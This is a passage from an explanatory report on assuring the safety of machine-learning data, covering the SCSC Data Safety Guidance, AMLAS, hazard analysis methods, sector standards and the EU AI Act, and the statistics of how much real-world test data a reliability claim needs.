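The error rates of public datasets don't necessarily apply to private ones. Northcutt and colleagues believe that companies' own datasets are often noisier than carefully prepared benchmarks. But a car manufacturer might spend far more on labelling than a university can, which would make its data cleaner. A company could estimate the error rate of its own data fairly cheaply. If people rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen labels and found 30 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of about one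 percentage point. To find out how common such faults are across an industry, many companies would have to do this and publish the results, including the bad ones.

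## Guidance, standards and laws on safety-related data

Whether a company rechecks its labels depends partly on whether a customer, a standard or a law requires it to. In January 2013, a group of engineers worried about data in safety-related systems began meeting. According to SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative*, they agreed that safety practices and standards did not deal with data well enough. The group has since written its own guidance, the University of York has published a method for machine learning, and standards bodies, regulators and the European Union have also produced documents.

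### From a draft to three volumes

The group circulated a first draft for outside review in January 2014 and has published an edition every year since 2015. It held some of its earlier meetings at companies such as Thales, Rolls-Royce and NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK. It scheduled its 99th meeting for June 2026.

In an early edition of its guidance on safety-related data, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) set out to make data a "first class citizen" in the design of safety-related systems. It noted that the police and criminal justice sector handles vast amounts of safety-related data, apparently without any safety standard that applies to it. The 2018 edition separated requirements from advice and background discussion. The SCSC added a section on machine learning in 2020 and an appendix on AI and autonomy in 2025.

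The Safety-Critical Systems Club released Version 4.0, a major rewrite in three volumes, in February 2026. The first volume contains the requirements, the second explains how to meet them, and the third gives the background. Some of the earlier advice is now a requirement, so a company that conformed to an older edition doesn't automatically conform to this one. Conformance is voluntary unless a formal standard or the company's own procedures require it. If another standard has its own objectives for data, those normally take precedence.

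### Twenty-four ways for data to go wrong

The guidance defines 24 data properties. They fall roughly into five groups:

| Problem | Properties whose loss causes it |
|---|---|
| The data is wrong, too coarse or contradictory | Integrity, accuracy, resolution, fidelity, consistency |
| There is too little data or too much | Completeness, continuity, "Goldilocks" |
| The data arrives late or in the wrong order, or somebody uses it after they should have stopped | Timeliness, priority, sequencing, lifetime, suppression, disposability |
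| The right people can't find, open or read the data, or the wrong people can | Availability, accessibility, intended destination, format, clarity |
| Nobody can trace, check or explain the data | Traceability, history, verifiability, analysability, explainability |

Some of the definitions differ from everyday usage. "Integrity" means that data is correct and unaltered, while "accuracy" means that it has enough detail for its intended use. If an annotator labels a child "object", the label lacks integrity. A box that shows only roughly where the child is standing lacks accuracy. Whether data has lost a property depends on what it is used for. A map from last year may be recent enough for planning a holiday but not for deciding whether a car is on a motorway.

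The Goldilocks property, that there is neither too much data nor too little, is a fairly recent addition. The Safety-Critical Systems Club explains it with a case in which several safety-critical systems shared a communication line. A faulty transmitter filled the line with random noise. The receivers checked every message for errors, but their designers had expected only occasional errors. Several times a second, some of the noise passed the checks by chance and looked like a valid message, which led to potentially lethal behaviour.

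A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A 16-bit check accepts about one random message in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. If the noise produces 200,000 possible messages a second, the number that pass is

$$\frac{200{,}000}{65{,}536} \approx 3 \text{ per second}$$

The check works as designed, and would be perfectly adequate if there were one corrupted message an hour.

### Six principles, fifty objectives

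The guidance applies six principles to data. Five adapt the software principles of Hawkins and colleagues: start from the hazards, keep the intent of the requirements as they become more detailed, show that the data and the system satisfy them, look for hazards that the design introduces, and match the confidence to the risk. A design can introduce a hazard through the way the system uses data. For example, an electronic sea chart may leave out small features when a navigator zooms out, so a rock disappears from the screen although it is still in the data. The sixth principle, new in version 4.0, is to maintain the other five whenever someone changes the data or the system, or uses either for a new purpose.

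The principles have 50 objectives under them, each with the evidence that a company should produce. To claim conformance, a company must show evidence that it meets the 47 objectives that use the word "shall". It can leave out the other three, which use "should", if it understands, documents and approves the consequences.

Those three objectives all concern real-world experience. One is to review past accidents and incidents involving data. Another, objective 3.f, is to include evidence from field or historical use "where available" when verifying the requirements. The third is to review the lessons from successful operation, failures and incidents. A manufacturer with no recordings from real roads can therefore conform to version 4.0 if it documents why. This is understandable, since a new system has no history of use and couldn't meet a strict rule. But an outsider can't tell from a claim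 of conformance whether anyone has compared the data with the real world.

### From missing children to an assurance level

Engineers give data a data safety assurance level, from 0 to 4, to decide how much evidence it needs. The SCSC describes the method in detail in its February 2025 edition and says in version 4.0 that the process is substantially the same. For example, suppose a manufacturer wants to use the detector from SMIRK, the simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, on real roads, and an assessor examines the human figures in the training images.

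The three figures are all adults, so the data lacks the property of completeness, and the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a child. The assessor rates severity on a five-point scale of minor, moderate, significant, major and catastrophic, where a single death counts as major.

Likelihood can be high, medium or low. It isn't a measured frequency, because engineers rarely have failure rates for data. The assessor considers five characteristics instead:

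| Characteristic | Possible judgement about the missing children | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how directly the fault leads to an accident | The car may not brake, but the driver still can | Medium |
| Dependency: how much the system relies on the data | The detector learns what pedestrians look like only from these images | High |
| Prevention: how easy it is to guard against the fault | Counting the children before training would be easy, but nobody does it | Not counted |
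| Detection: how likely someone is to notice the fault in time | Engineers at another company test the detector with a child figure | Medium |
| Correction: how easily the system can work around the fault | Nothing in the car corrects a missed detection | High |

The assessor then takes the lowest likelihood in the table, here medium, because one good defence can be enough to prevent an accident. The SCSC admits that this may seem odd. A defence counts only if it exists, so the headcount, though easy, doesn't lower the likelihood until somebody introduces it.

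The default matrix for combining severity and likelihood is equivalent to a short formula. Let $s$ run from 0 for minor to 4 for catastrophic, and let $l$ be 1 for high, 0 for medium and −1 for low. The assurance level is

$$L = \min\big(4,\ \max(0,\ s + l)\big)$$

For the missing children, $s = 3$ and $l = 0$, so the level is 3. If the manufacturer introduces the headcount and the assessor accepts that it makes the fault easy to guard against, the likelihood falls to low and the level drops to 2.

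The 2025 edition lists 13 general measures for reducing data risks and highly recommends 3 of them at levels 1 and 2, 12 at level 3, and all 13 at level 4. One line in the likelihood table can therefore reduce the number of highly recommended measures from 12 to 3. A headcount may justify that reduction for children, but it covers only the groups that somebody thought to count, so it wouldn't reveal that the images contain no wheelchair users.

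The severity rating is also debatable. A fault in the training data affects every car with the same detector, so another assessor might consider deaths across the whole fleet. Several deaths count as catastrophic, which raises the level to 4 at medium likelihood and 3 at low likelihood. The SCSC allows companies to adapt the definitions and the matrix if they record the changes, so two careful companies can give the same data different levels. It also stresses that the level indicates how rigorous the assurance argument needs to be and isn't a statistical measure.

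### Treating the risk

The manufacturer can avoid a risk by changing the design, treat it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, for example through insurance, which pays for injuries but doesn't prevent them. To treat the risk, the manufacturer might write a requirement that the training images include children of every height expected on the road. It would trace this requirement to the hazard of missing a pedestrian, add the images, retrain the detector, and document that the new data meets the requirement. Another of the 13 measures is to record where the test data came from, such as an established system supported by field evidence.

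Other measures, such as storing the images in several places and protecting them with checksums (short codes calculated from a file to detect changes), would preserve the dataset but not supply the missing images of children. These measures suit operational data better. SMIRK's detection threshold of 0.448, for example, is a single number in a settings file. A checksum can show that the file has changed, and a range check can reject an impossible value such as 44.8.

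The 2025 edition of the SCSC's guidance describes "safety by compliance" as hard to achieve for training data because there are few standards and little guidance. In British safety practice, companies often have to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reduction would take far more money or effort than it was worth. The SCSC finds no generally agreed version of this principle for data. The assessor can therefore conclude that the manufacturer needs more children in its images, but the guidance doesn't specify how many would be enough.

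### AMLAS and the data that builds a model

The University of York's AMLAS sets out six stages for producing a safety case for a single machine-learning component. The third stage covers only the data that developers use to build and test the model, whereas the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance covers everything from maps to maintenance records. The university published AMLAS as guidance in 2021, and the journal version by Paterson and colleagues appeared in 2025.

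In this stage, developers first turn the component's safety requirements into requirements for the data. They then produce three datasets, divided as in SMIRK into development data, internal test data, and verification data for the independent final check. Next, they validate the data by checking it against the requirements and considering how it differs from the real environment. Finally, they write the argument that the data is sufficient.

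The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Data is relevant if it matches the system and the place where it will operate, and complete if it covers all the conditions that matter. It is accurate if errors in collection and labelling stay within acceptable limits, and balanced if each class has enough examples.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate these with a detector for British road signs. The last column describes how developers might deal with each requirement.

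| Criterion | Example requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every sign in the images is one found on UK roads | They find that the images come from Germany and remove the signs that don't apply |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | They train the annotators and check a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | They combine rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
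| Completeness | The data covers every viable combination of conditions | They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones |

The completeness requirement is more demanding than it looks. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The number of combinations is

$$4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$$

for each type of sign. Not all of them are viable, but ten images of each would still come to as many as 17,280 images of stop signs alone. Adding one more feature with four levels would multiply this by four. Paterson and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to achieve in an open environment. Using synthetic images fills the gap on paper, but the developers then need evidence that simulated rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

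Combining the wildlife signs into one class makes the number of images per class more even, but the detector can no longer distinguish a warning about deer from one about wild horses. That may not matter if a driver should react to both in the same way. The developers need to justify that assumption, because image counts can't show whether it is true.

The verification data must be accurate and relevant but needn't be balanced or complete. Engineers deliberately include many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, because these help reveal weaknesses. However, neither the balanced development data nor the difficult verification data reflects how often each condition occurs on the road. To estimate the miss rate in service, developers also need the operational profile, which they have to get from another source.

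### The harder half of the argument

The AMLAS argument about data rests on two claims. The first is that the data meets its requirements, with separate evidence for each of the four criteria. The second is that the requirements are good enough that data meeting them makes it possible to develop a safe model.

The first claim is easier to support. A developer can count the signs, inspect a sample of the boxes and read the records of where the images came from. To support the second, the developer has to explain, for instance, why equal numbers of each sign are the right choice when missing a stop sign is much more dangerous than missing a parking sign. AMLAS calls for a report that justifies the requirements, using expert review and statistics where necessary. Paterson and colleagues include how to justify such data criteria from a safety perspective in their list of open questions.

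A developer could answer part of this question by training the detector with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 stop signs, repeating each run with several random seeds, and finding where the miss rate stops improving. The requirement would then be based on measurements, at least for the conditions in the test data. SMIRK's safety case shows that a small team can complete the whole AMLAS argument for a simulated car.

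### Looking for hazards in the data process

Both methods require engineers to know what could go wrong with the data. One way to find out is to adapt hazard analysis, which engineers have long used for physical systems. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group of experts divides a system into parts. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with what each part is supposed to do, and discuss what would happen if the part deviated in that way. In a chemical plant, they might combine "less" with "water" and ask whether a tank would overheat.

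*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to machine learning and calls the result HILLS. HILLS analyses a system at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. The second level includes data collection, labelling and preprocessing. The guide words also take on new meanings. For example, "less" refers to too little data rather than, say, too little water, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting.

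Qi and colleagues use the example of an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera. The system-level hazard is that the robot follows an erratic path into an unsafe area, which might happen because the camera sends no data or because the model misclassifies the camera's images. They then look for causes of misclassification in the development process, where labelling mistakes or missing data can make the model's predictions inaccurate. They call this a latent hazard, because a wrong label can't directly damage anything.

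The remedies differ between the two levels. At the system level, a second sensor that uses sound can guide the robot when the camera fails. At the development level, the remedies concern the data itself. For example, Qi and colleagues suggest detecting deliberately contaminated data with a detector that uses records of where the data came from.

For SMIRK, combining "less" with "data collection" might lead someone to ask whether there are enough images of children. Combining "part of" with "labelling" could lead them to ask whether the definition of a pedestrian leaves out wheelchair users. The words only prompt a discussion, so the result still depends on who takes part.

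The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) illustrates this limitation with a real HAZOP from 2020 that used guide words from the data guidance. The HAZOP's leader realised that the team had missed some failures. They had considered that the system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. A car can discard one blurred image and use the next, but it has no working camera if it discards every image for a minute. The SCSC added the guide word "insufficient" in the same edition as the Goldilocks property.

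Other researchers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw the people and machines that give instructions, the processes they control, and the feedback they receive. They then ask when a wrong, missing, late or cut-short instruction would be dangerous. In labelling, the controller might be a manager who instructs annotators and checks samples of their work. If the manager never checks a sample with children in it, the feedback is inadequate, and wrong instructions may go uncorrected.

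*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), by some of the HILLS researchers, introduces DeepSTPA, which extends these control loops to the development of the model, including its data. Its case study is an automatic emergency braking system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA and another established method to text-to-image systems. It examines data processing as well as the finished product, and reports social and ethical hazards in addition to technical failures. These studies suggest that hazard analysis can be useful for data even when the analysts know little about the model.

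### What different sectors ask for

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. IEC PAS 63621:2026 and ISO/TS 24971-2 apply to medical devices. The latter extends guidance on the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. EASA, the European aviation regulator, published proposals on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

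Other documents apply to many sectors. Like the ETSI metrics, the ISO/IEC 5259 series defines measures of data quality for machine learning, and it adds processes for managing that quality. The February 2025 draft of the Japan AI Safety Institute's data quality guide borrows its structure, which includes the coverage, uniformity and validity of a dataset, from a Japanese guideline on machine-learning quality. In the guideline, coverage means having enough data for every relevant situation, while uniformity means that situations appear about as often as they do in reality. The two can conflict. If children make up 1% of pedestrians on a road, a uniform set of 1,000 pedestrians contains about ten children, which is probably too few to cover their different heights, clothes and movements.

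Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Companies must record where the data came from, look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps in the data that could prevent them from complying with the Act. Companies must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

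| Document | Field | Status | Binding? | Data evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Safety Guidance 4.0 | Any | Published February 2026 | Only if a standard or company rule requires it | Requirements linked to hazards, assurance levels, and records of verification |
| AMLAS | Machine-learning components | Guidance 2021, journal version 2025 | No | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, with reasons for the requirements |
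| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Specification, December 2024 | No | Safety analysis, requirements, verification and validation for each dataset |
| EASA's AI proposals | Aviation | Proposed November 2025 | Not as proposals | Data that is complete and representative of the operating domain, with independent test data |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Any | Main parts published 2024–2025 | No | Data quality measures and a managed process |
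| Japan's data quality guide | Any | Draft February 2025 | No | Coverage, uniformity and validity |
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI in the EU | In force since 2024, duties apply later | Yes | Relevant and representative data, with records of origin, bias checks and gaps |

Voluntary documents can still have an effect, because a customer can write them into a contract and a court may ask whether a company followed accepted practice. Only one document in the table is a law, and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

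Article 10 doesn't apply directly to SMIRK's real-world counterparts. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own EU safety rules, but requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when adding to those rules. Car makers may therefore eventually face similar duties for their training data.

Almost all of the documents cover, in some form, whether data is complete, correct and representative of the intended use. They differ in what they compare the data with. The SCSC starts from hazards, EASA from the operating domain, and Article 10 from the intended purpose. None sets a numerical threshold, so a company has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, for example for children on country roads, and show that its answer is reasonable.

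### Whether the methods prevent accidents

The growth of this literature is strong evidence that engineers, regulators and lawmakers are concerned about data, but much weaker evidence that their methods make systems safer. No published study appears to compare accident rates between companies that use any of these methods and companies that don't. Article 10 can't be evaluated this way yet because nobody has to comply with it.

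The published applications mostly show that people can carry out the methods. Paterson and colleagues describe uses of AMLAS for a system that recommends doses for sepsis treatment, a wildfire detector, and SMIRK. In the sepsis project, clinicians, developers and safety engineers found it difficult to define unsafe treatment and had to work out together how the model could contribute to it. This work was useful and might not have happened without a structured method, but the project had no comparison group of engineers working without AMLAS.

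Another application, a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, produced a more mixed result. Hazards appeared during deployment that the design stages had not identified. In one, the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team returned to its original hazard analysis, as AMLAS intends. This is evidence that a careful analysis beforehand can miss a hazard, which supports continued monitoring.

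AMLAS is being evaluated further in research case studies, which Paterson and colleagues expect to provide qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case. A clear safety case can still be wrong; the signalling on the Cambrian line had a safety argument, a required integrity level and an independent assessor, yet it lost the speed limits after a restart.

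Measuring the effect on accidents would be very difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that systems built without a method have one serious accident per 1,000 system-years, and that the method halves this rate. Researchers follow two equally large groups of systems, one built with the method and one without. If the groups have $a$ and $b$ accidents, a rough test of the difference is

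$$z = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{a + b}}$$

By convention, a result of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. To expect a result that high, researchers would need to follow each group for about 24,000 system-years, long enough to see about 24 accidents in one group and 12 in the other. Even then, the difference could arise because companies that choose to use the method are more careful.

An experiment on finding faults would be more practical. Researchers could plant known faults in SMIRK's public dataset, for example by mislabelling some pedestrians and removing one type of figure, such as children. They could then randomly assign teams to use the Data Safety Guidance, AMLAS, HILLS or their own judgement, and give each team the same number of hours. They would need to count both the faults each team finds and its false alarms, since a team that flags everything will find every fault.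 The experiment would show whether the 24 properties help people notice such faults, though it wouldn't measure accidents.

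## How much real-world data a safety claim needs

The standards leave it to the manufacturer to decide how many images of children are enough. If its claim includes a number, such as "the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000", it can use statistics to calculate the minimum amount of test data needed to support that claim.

### A test without failures

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of $p$. Testers show it $n$ pedestrians, which they draw from real use at random and independently of one another. The chance that the detector finds all of them is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers look for the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

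$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. To bring that limit down to 1 miss in 10,000, the detector must find about 30,000 pedestrians without missing any. SMIRK's requirement of a miss rate of at most 7% would need only 42 pedestrians.

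A single miss raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the testers need roughly 47,000 pedestrians. A good detector can also fail the test by bad luck. If it misses 1 in 100,000 pedestrians, a tenth of the claimed rate, it still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 30,000.

The numbers become much larger if the claim is about a rare condition. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 children who step out from behind a parked car, and that such a child appears in 1 of every 10,000 recorded scenes. Random recording would have to produce

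$$30{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 300 \text{ million scenes}$$

to supply enough of them. At one scene per second, a single car would have to record for nine and a half years without a break.

The manufacturer could save storage and labelling costs by keeping only the relevant scenes, but its cars would still have to encounter those scenes. It would also have to select them without relying on the detector, because the detector would leave out scenes where it had missed a child.

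### How often each condition occurs

As with the children on the road beside a school, the overall failure rate depends on the operational profile. Suppose a detector fails in 1 of 100 encounters in night rain and in 1 of 100,000 elsewhere. If night rain makes up 0.1% of use, the overall rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.999 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00002$$

In a wetter region, where night rain makes up 2% of use, it is

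$$0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00021$$

A random test of 30,000 encounters in the drier region would include only about 30 in night rain. The detector would have a 55% chance of passing without a failure, and the claim that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters would be true in that region. In the wetter region, the same detector would fail about twice as often as claimed.

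According to the National Academies, this problem is common in medical imaging, when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients uses a system trained on data from a university hospital. Conventional software has it too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Testers can at least recalculate the overall failure rate for a new region if they have measured the rate in each condition, but not if they have only the overall rate.

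A simulator can generate any number of night-rain scenes and may help to estimate the failure rate of 1 in 100. It can't supply the night-rain frequencies of 0.1% or 2%, because its users decide how often it rains. Those frequencies have to come from weather records, traffic counts or recordings of real journeys. They are easier to obtain than failure rates because nobody has to label pedestrians. If 2% of 10,000 randomly chosen journeys involve night rain, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points.

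The National Academies recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. This prevents good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones in rare conditions, but each scenario needs its own test data. Fifty scenarios, each with a target error rate of 1 in 10,000, would need about 1.5 million failure-free trials in total.

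### Wrong labels in the test

So far the testers have always known whether the detector was right. In practice they compare its answers with labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose there are two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The detector is wrong at a rate of $e$, and the labels are independently wrong at a rate of $r$. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the apparent error rate is

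$$e(1-r) + (1-e)r = e + r - 2er$$

If 1% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect detector appears to be wrong 1% of the time, and a detector with a true error rate of 0.01% appears to be wrong 1.0098% of the time. In a test of 30,000 images, the perfect detector would disagree with about 300 labels and the other with about 303, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 17 either way. To tell the two detectors apart, testers would need around four million images and would have to know the label error rate almost exactly. A label error rate of 1% is optimistic, given that Northcutt and colleagues found an average of at least 3.3% in popular test sets.

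Instead of rechecking all 30,000 labels, people can check only the 300 or so images where the label and the detector disagree. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same image too rarely to matter much. But the annotator and the detector may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. The label and the detector then agree, so nobody rechecks the image. If all of a detector's misses are of this kind, it can get a perfect score.

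In software testing, the "test oracle" is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is the labels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of the debate since their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then matter more than the number of trials.

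### Testing around each image

An ordinary test counts each image as one trial, although a slightly brighter version of the same image might get a different answer. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a model that also tests the surroundings of each image and combines the results with the operational profile. It has four steps:

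1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. A cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer.
2. Use collected data to estimate the probability $Op_i$ that an input in real use falls into cell $i$.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and measure the share $\lambda_i$ that the network gets wrong. This is a test of local robustness.
4. Add up the results, weighted by the profile:

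$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The result $\lambda$ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input. The model also calculates an upper limit on $\lambda$ from the uncertainty in both sets of estimates.

Dong and colleagues show how the operational profile changes a network's estimated error rate, using points in a square that belong to one of two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate is 0.0030 if every cell counts equally and 0.0049 if the cells are weighted by the operational profile. The second estimate is higher because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where points are also common.

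Images are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore use another neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile from those numbers, and test the surroundings of only a random sample of images.

The experiments used three synthetic sets of points and two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). They also included tests of a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects in a tank and a physical ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The robot is the closest to real use, but it is still a research demonstration. The digits and photographs are real, but their makers didn't collect them to show how often a safety-critical system would meet each one.

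The model depends on seven assumptions, one of which is that the collected data represents the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers usually balance their training data so that the network performs well on every class.

Some cells contain no collected data, so nobody knows the correct answer for them. The network's own vote supplies that answer, on the assumption that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If the network gets 90% of the inputs in such a cell wrong, the vote will almost certainly produce the wrong answer, and the recorded error rate will be 10% instead of 90%. This is most likely to happen where the training data has a gap.

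In the example with the square, the network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the model's estimate of 0.49%. If the test points came from the same operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity. The difference could be chance if the test set was small. Otherwise, at least one assumption is probably wrong, and the model's upper limit, also 0.49%, doesn't account for that. Local testing gets more evidence from each real image, but developers still need real-world data for the operational profile.

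### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. For critical equipment in civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The rule of three applies to hours as well as images, so a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates the average wait for a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

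Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second. For a learned component, the bottleneck is instead collecting the data, since a network can process 30,000 images quickly once someone has collected them.

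Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures improved by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain, so each further improvement takes longer. The same probably happens when developers fill gaps in training data, because they notice the common gaps first.

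Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not a low enough one for systems such as avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can still quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

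One solution is to design the system so that its safety depends less on its software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry once barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. About 30,000 trials without a failure could support that figure, and any further reduction in risk would have to come from separate safety mechanisms.

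Suppose a car has two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. The same 30,000 pedestrians could test both detectors, whereas a direct test of the combined claim would need 300 million. But the testers would have to know that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also show that testers can't confirm independence at very low failure rates without the very long tests they wanted to avoid.

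### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that each trial is independent of the others. Video rarely satisfies this. Suppose the 30,000 test images show 1,000 pedestrians in 30 frames each. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same person in the next. A standard correction for $n$ images in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

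where $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 1, the test has only 1,000 independent trials and supports a limit of 0.3%, thirty times weaker than it first appeared. With $\rho$ at 0.5, it has about 1,900.

Pedestrians in a dataset may share weather, a street or a camera. SMIRK's 4,928 pedestrian scenarios use only eight human figures, so for a weakness that depends on a person's appearance, they provide closer to eight trials than 4,928.

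### When the world or the system changes

Developers often assume that training, test and operational data come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls this the closed-world assumption and notes that the environments of safety-critical autonomous systems change during service. If only the mix of conditions changes, as when night rain increases from 0.1% to 2% of use, testers who have results for each condition can reweight those results without repeating the tests.

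Developers can't test a system on something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new type of vehicle. They can test a monitor that detects unfamiliar objects by using objects they deliberately left out of the training data. The National Academies warn that the result is valid only if those objects are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

If the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period. Butler and Finelli conclude that this requires even more testing than estimating a constant rate, which was already impractical for the systems they studied.

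The system can change too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that correcting a program may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the corrected program seems to be a long run without failures caused by the correction. Retraining a network raises the same problem, since it can change the network's answer to any input. Suppose a company needs three months to collect 30,000 new encounters but retrains its detector every month. If it tests each version only on new encounters, it will never complete a test. It could reuse old recordings, but if developers use the results to improve the next version, the recordings gradually stop being an independent test.

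### Prior evidence

Testers usually have some evidence before they start. If an earlier version of the detector found 20,000 pedestrians without a miss and the new version were certain to be at least as good, another 10,000 would be enough. Simulated trials could also count, to the extent that they predict real ones. It is hard to decide how much weight to give such evidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

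They also calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successes, this is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the next product falls short.

Bayesian statistics can combine such beliefs with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no useful prior knowledge who sees a program run for $t$ hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. Suppose a program is required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, but has been tested for only a thousand. In their example, an observer who concludes that it meets the requirement must have given it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. Almost all the confidence then comes from the prior belief,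 so the evidence for that belief needs as much scrutiny as the test.

### Targeted sampling

Testers can also reduce the number of trials by concentrating on conditions where they expect failures, then weighting the results by the operational profile. Dong and colleagues mention two sampling methods meant to reduce the effort of estimating a neural network's accuracy in operation. One divides the data into groups using information from the network, and the other uses signs of which inputs the network is likely to misclassify.

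Suppose testers in the wetter region want to estimate the overall failure rate of the detector that has trouble with night rain. The rate is 0.00021, and they want a standard error of 0.00005. Random sampling would take about 84,000 encounters. With the best mix of conditions, they would need only about 10,400. Of these, 4,100 (39%) would be in night rain, which makes up 2% of use.

However, the testers can work out this mix only if they already have a good idea of the failure rate in each condition. The remaining 6,300 encounters would probably produce no failures, which would put an upper limit of about 1 in 2,100 on the failure rate outside night rain, more than twice the overall rate they are trying to estimate. If the detector also had trouble with low sun, and nobody had made that a separate condition, the testers could easily miss the problem with the smaller sample.

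## What practitioners say about data, and why it is not shared

A manufacturer that needs 30,000 encounters with children for a safety claim may already have some of them in its archives, but outside researchers, assessors and rival companies usually can't see them. Researchers can learn about private data by interviewing the people who work with it. They can ask why a team chose certain images or who first noticed a fault, details that datasets and accident reports rarely include.

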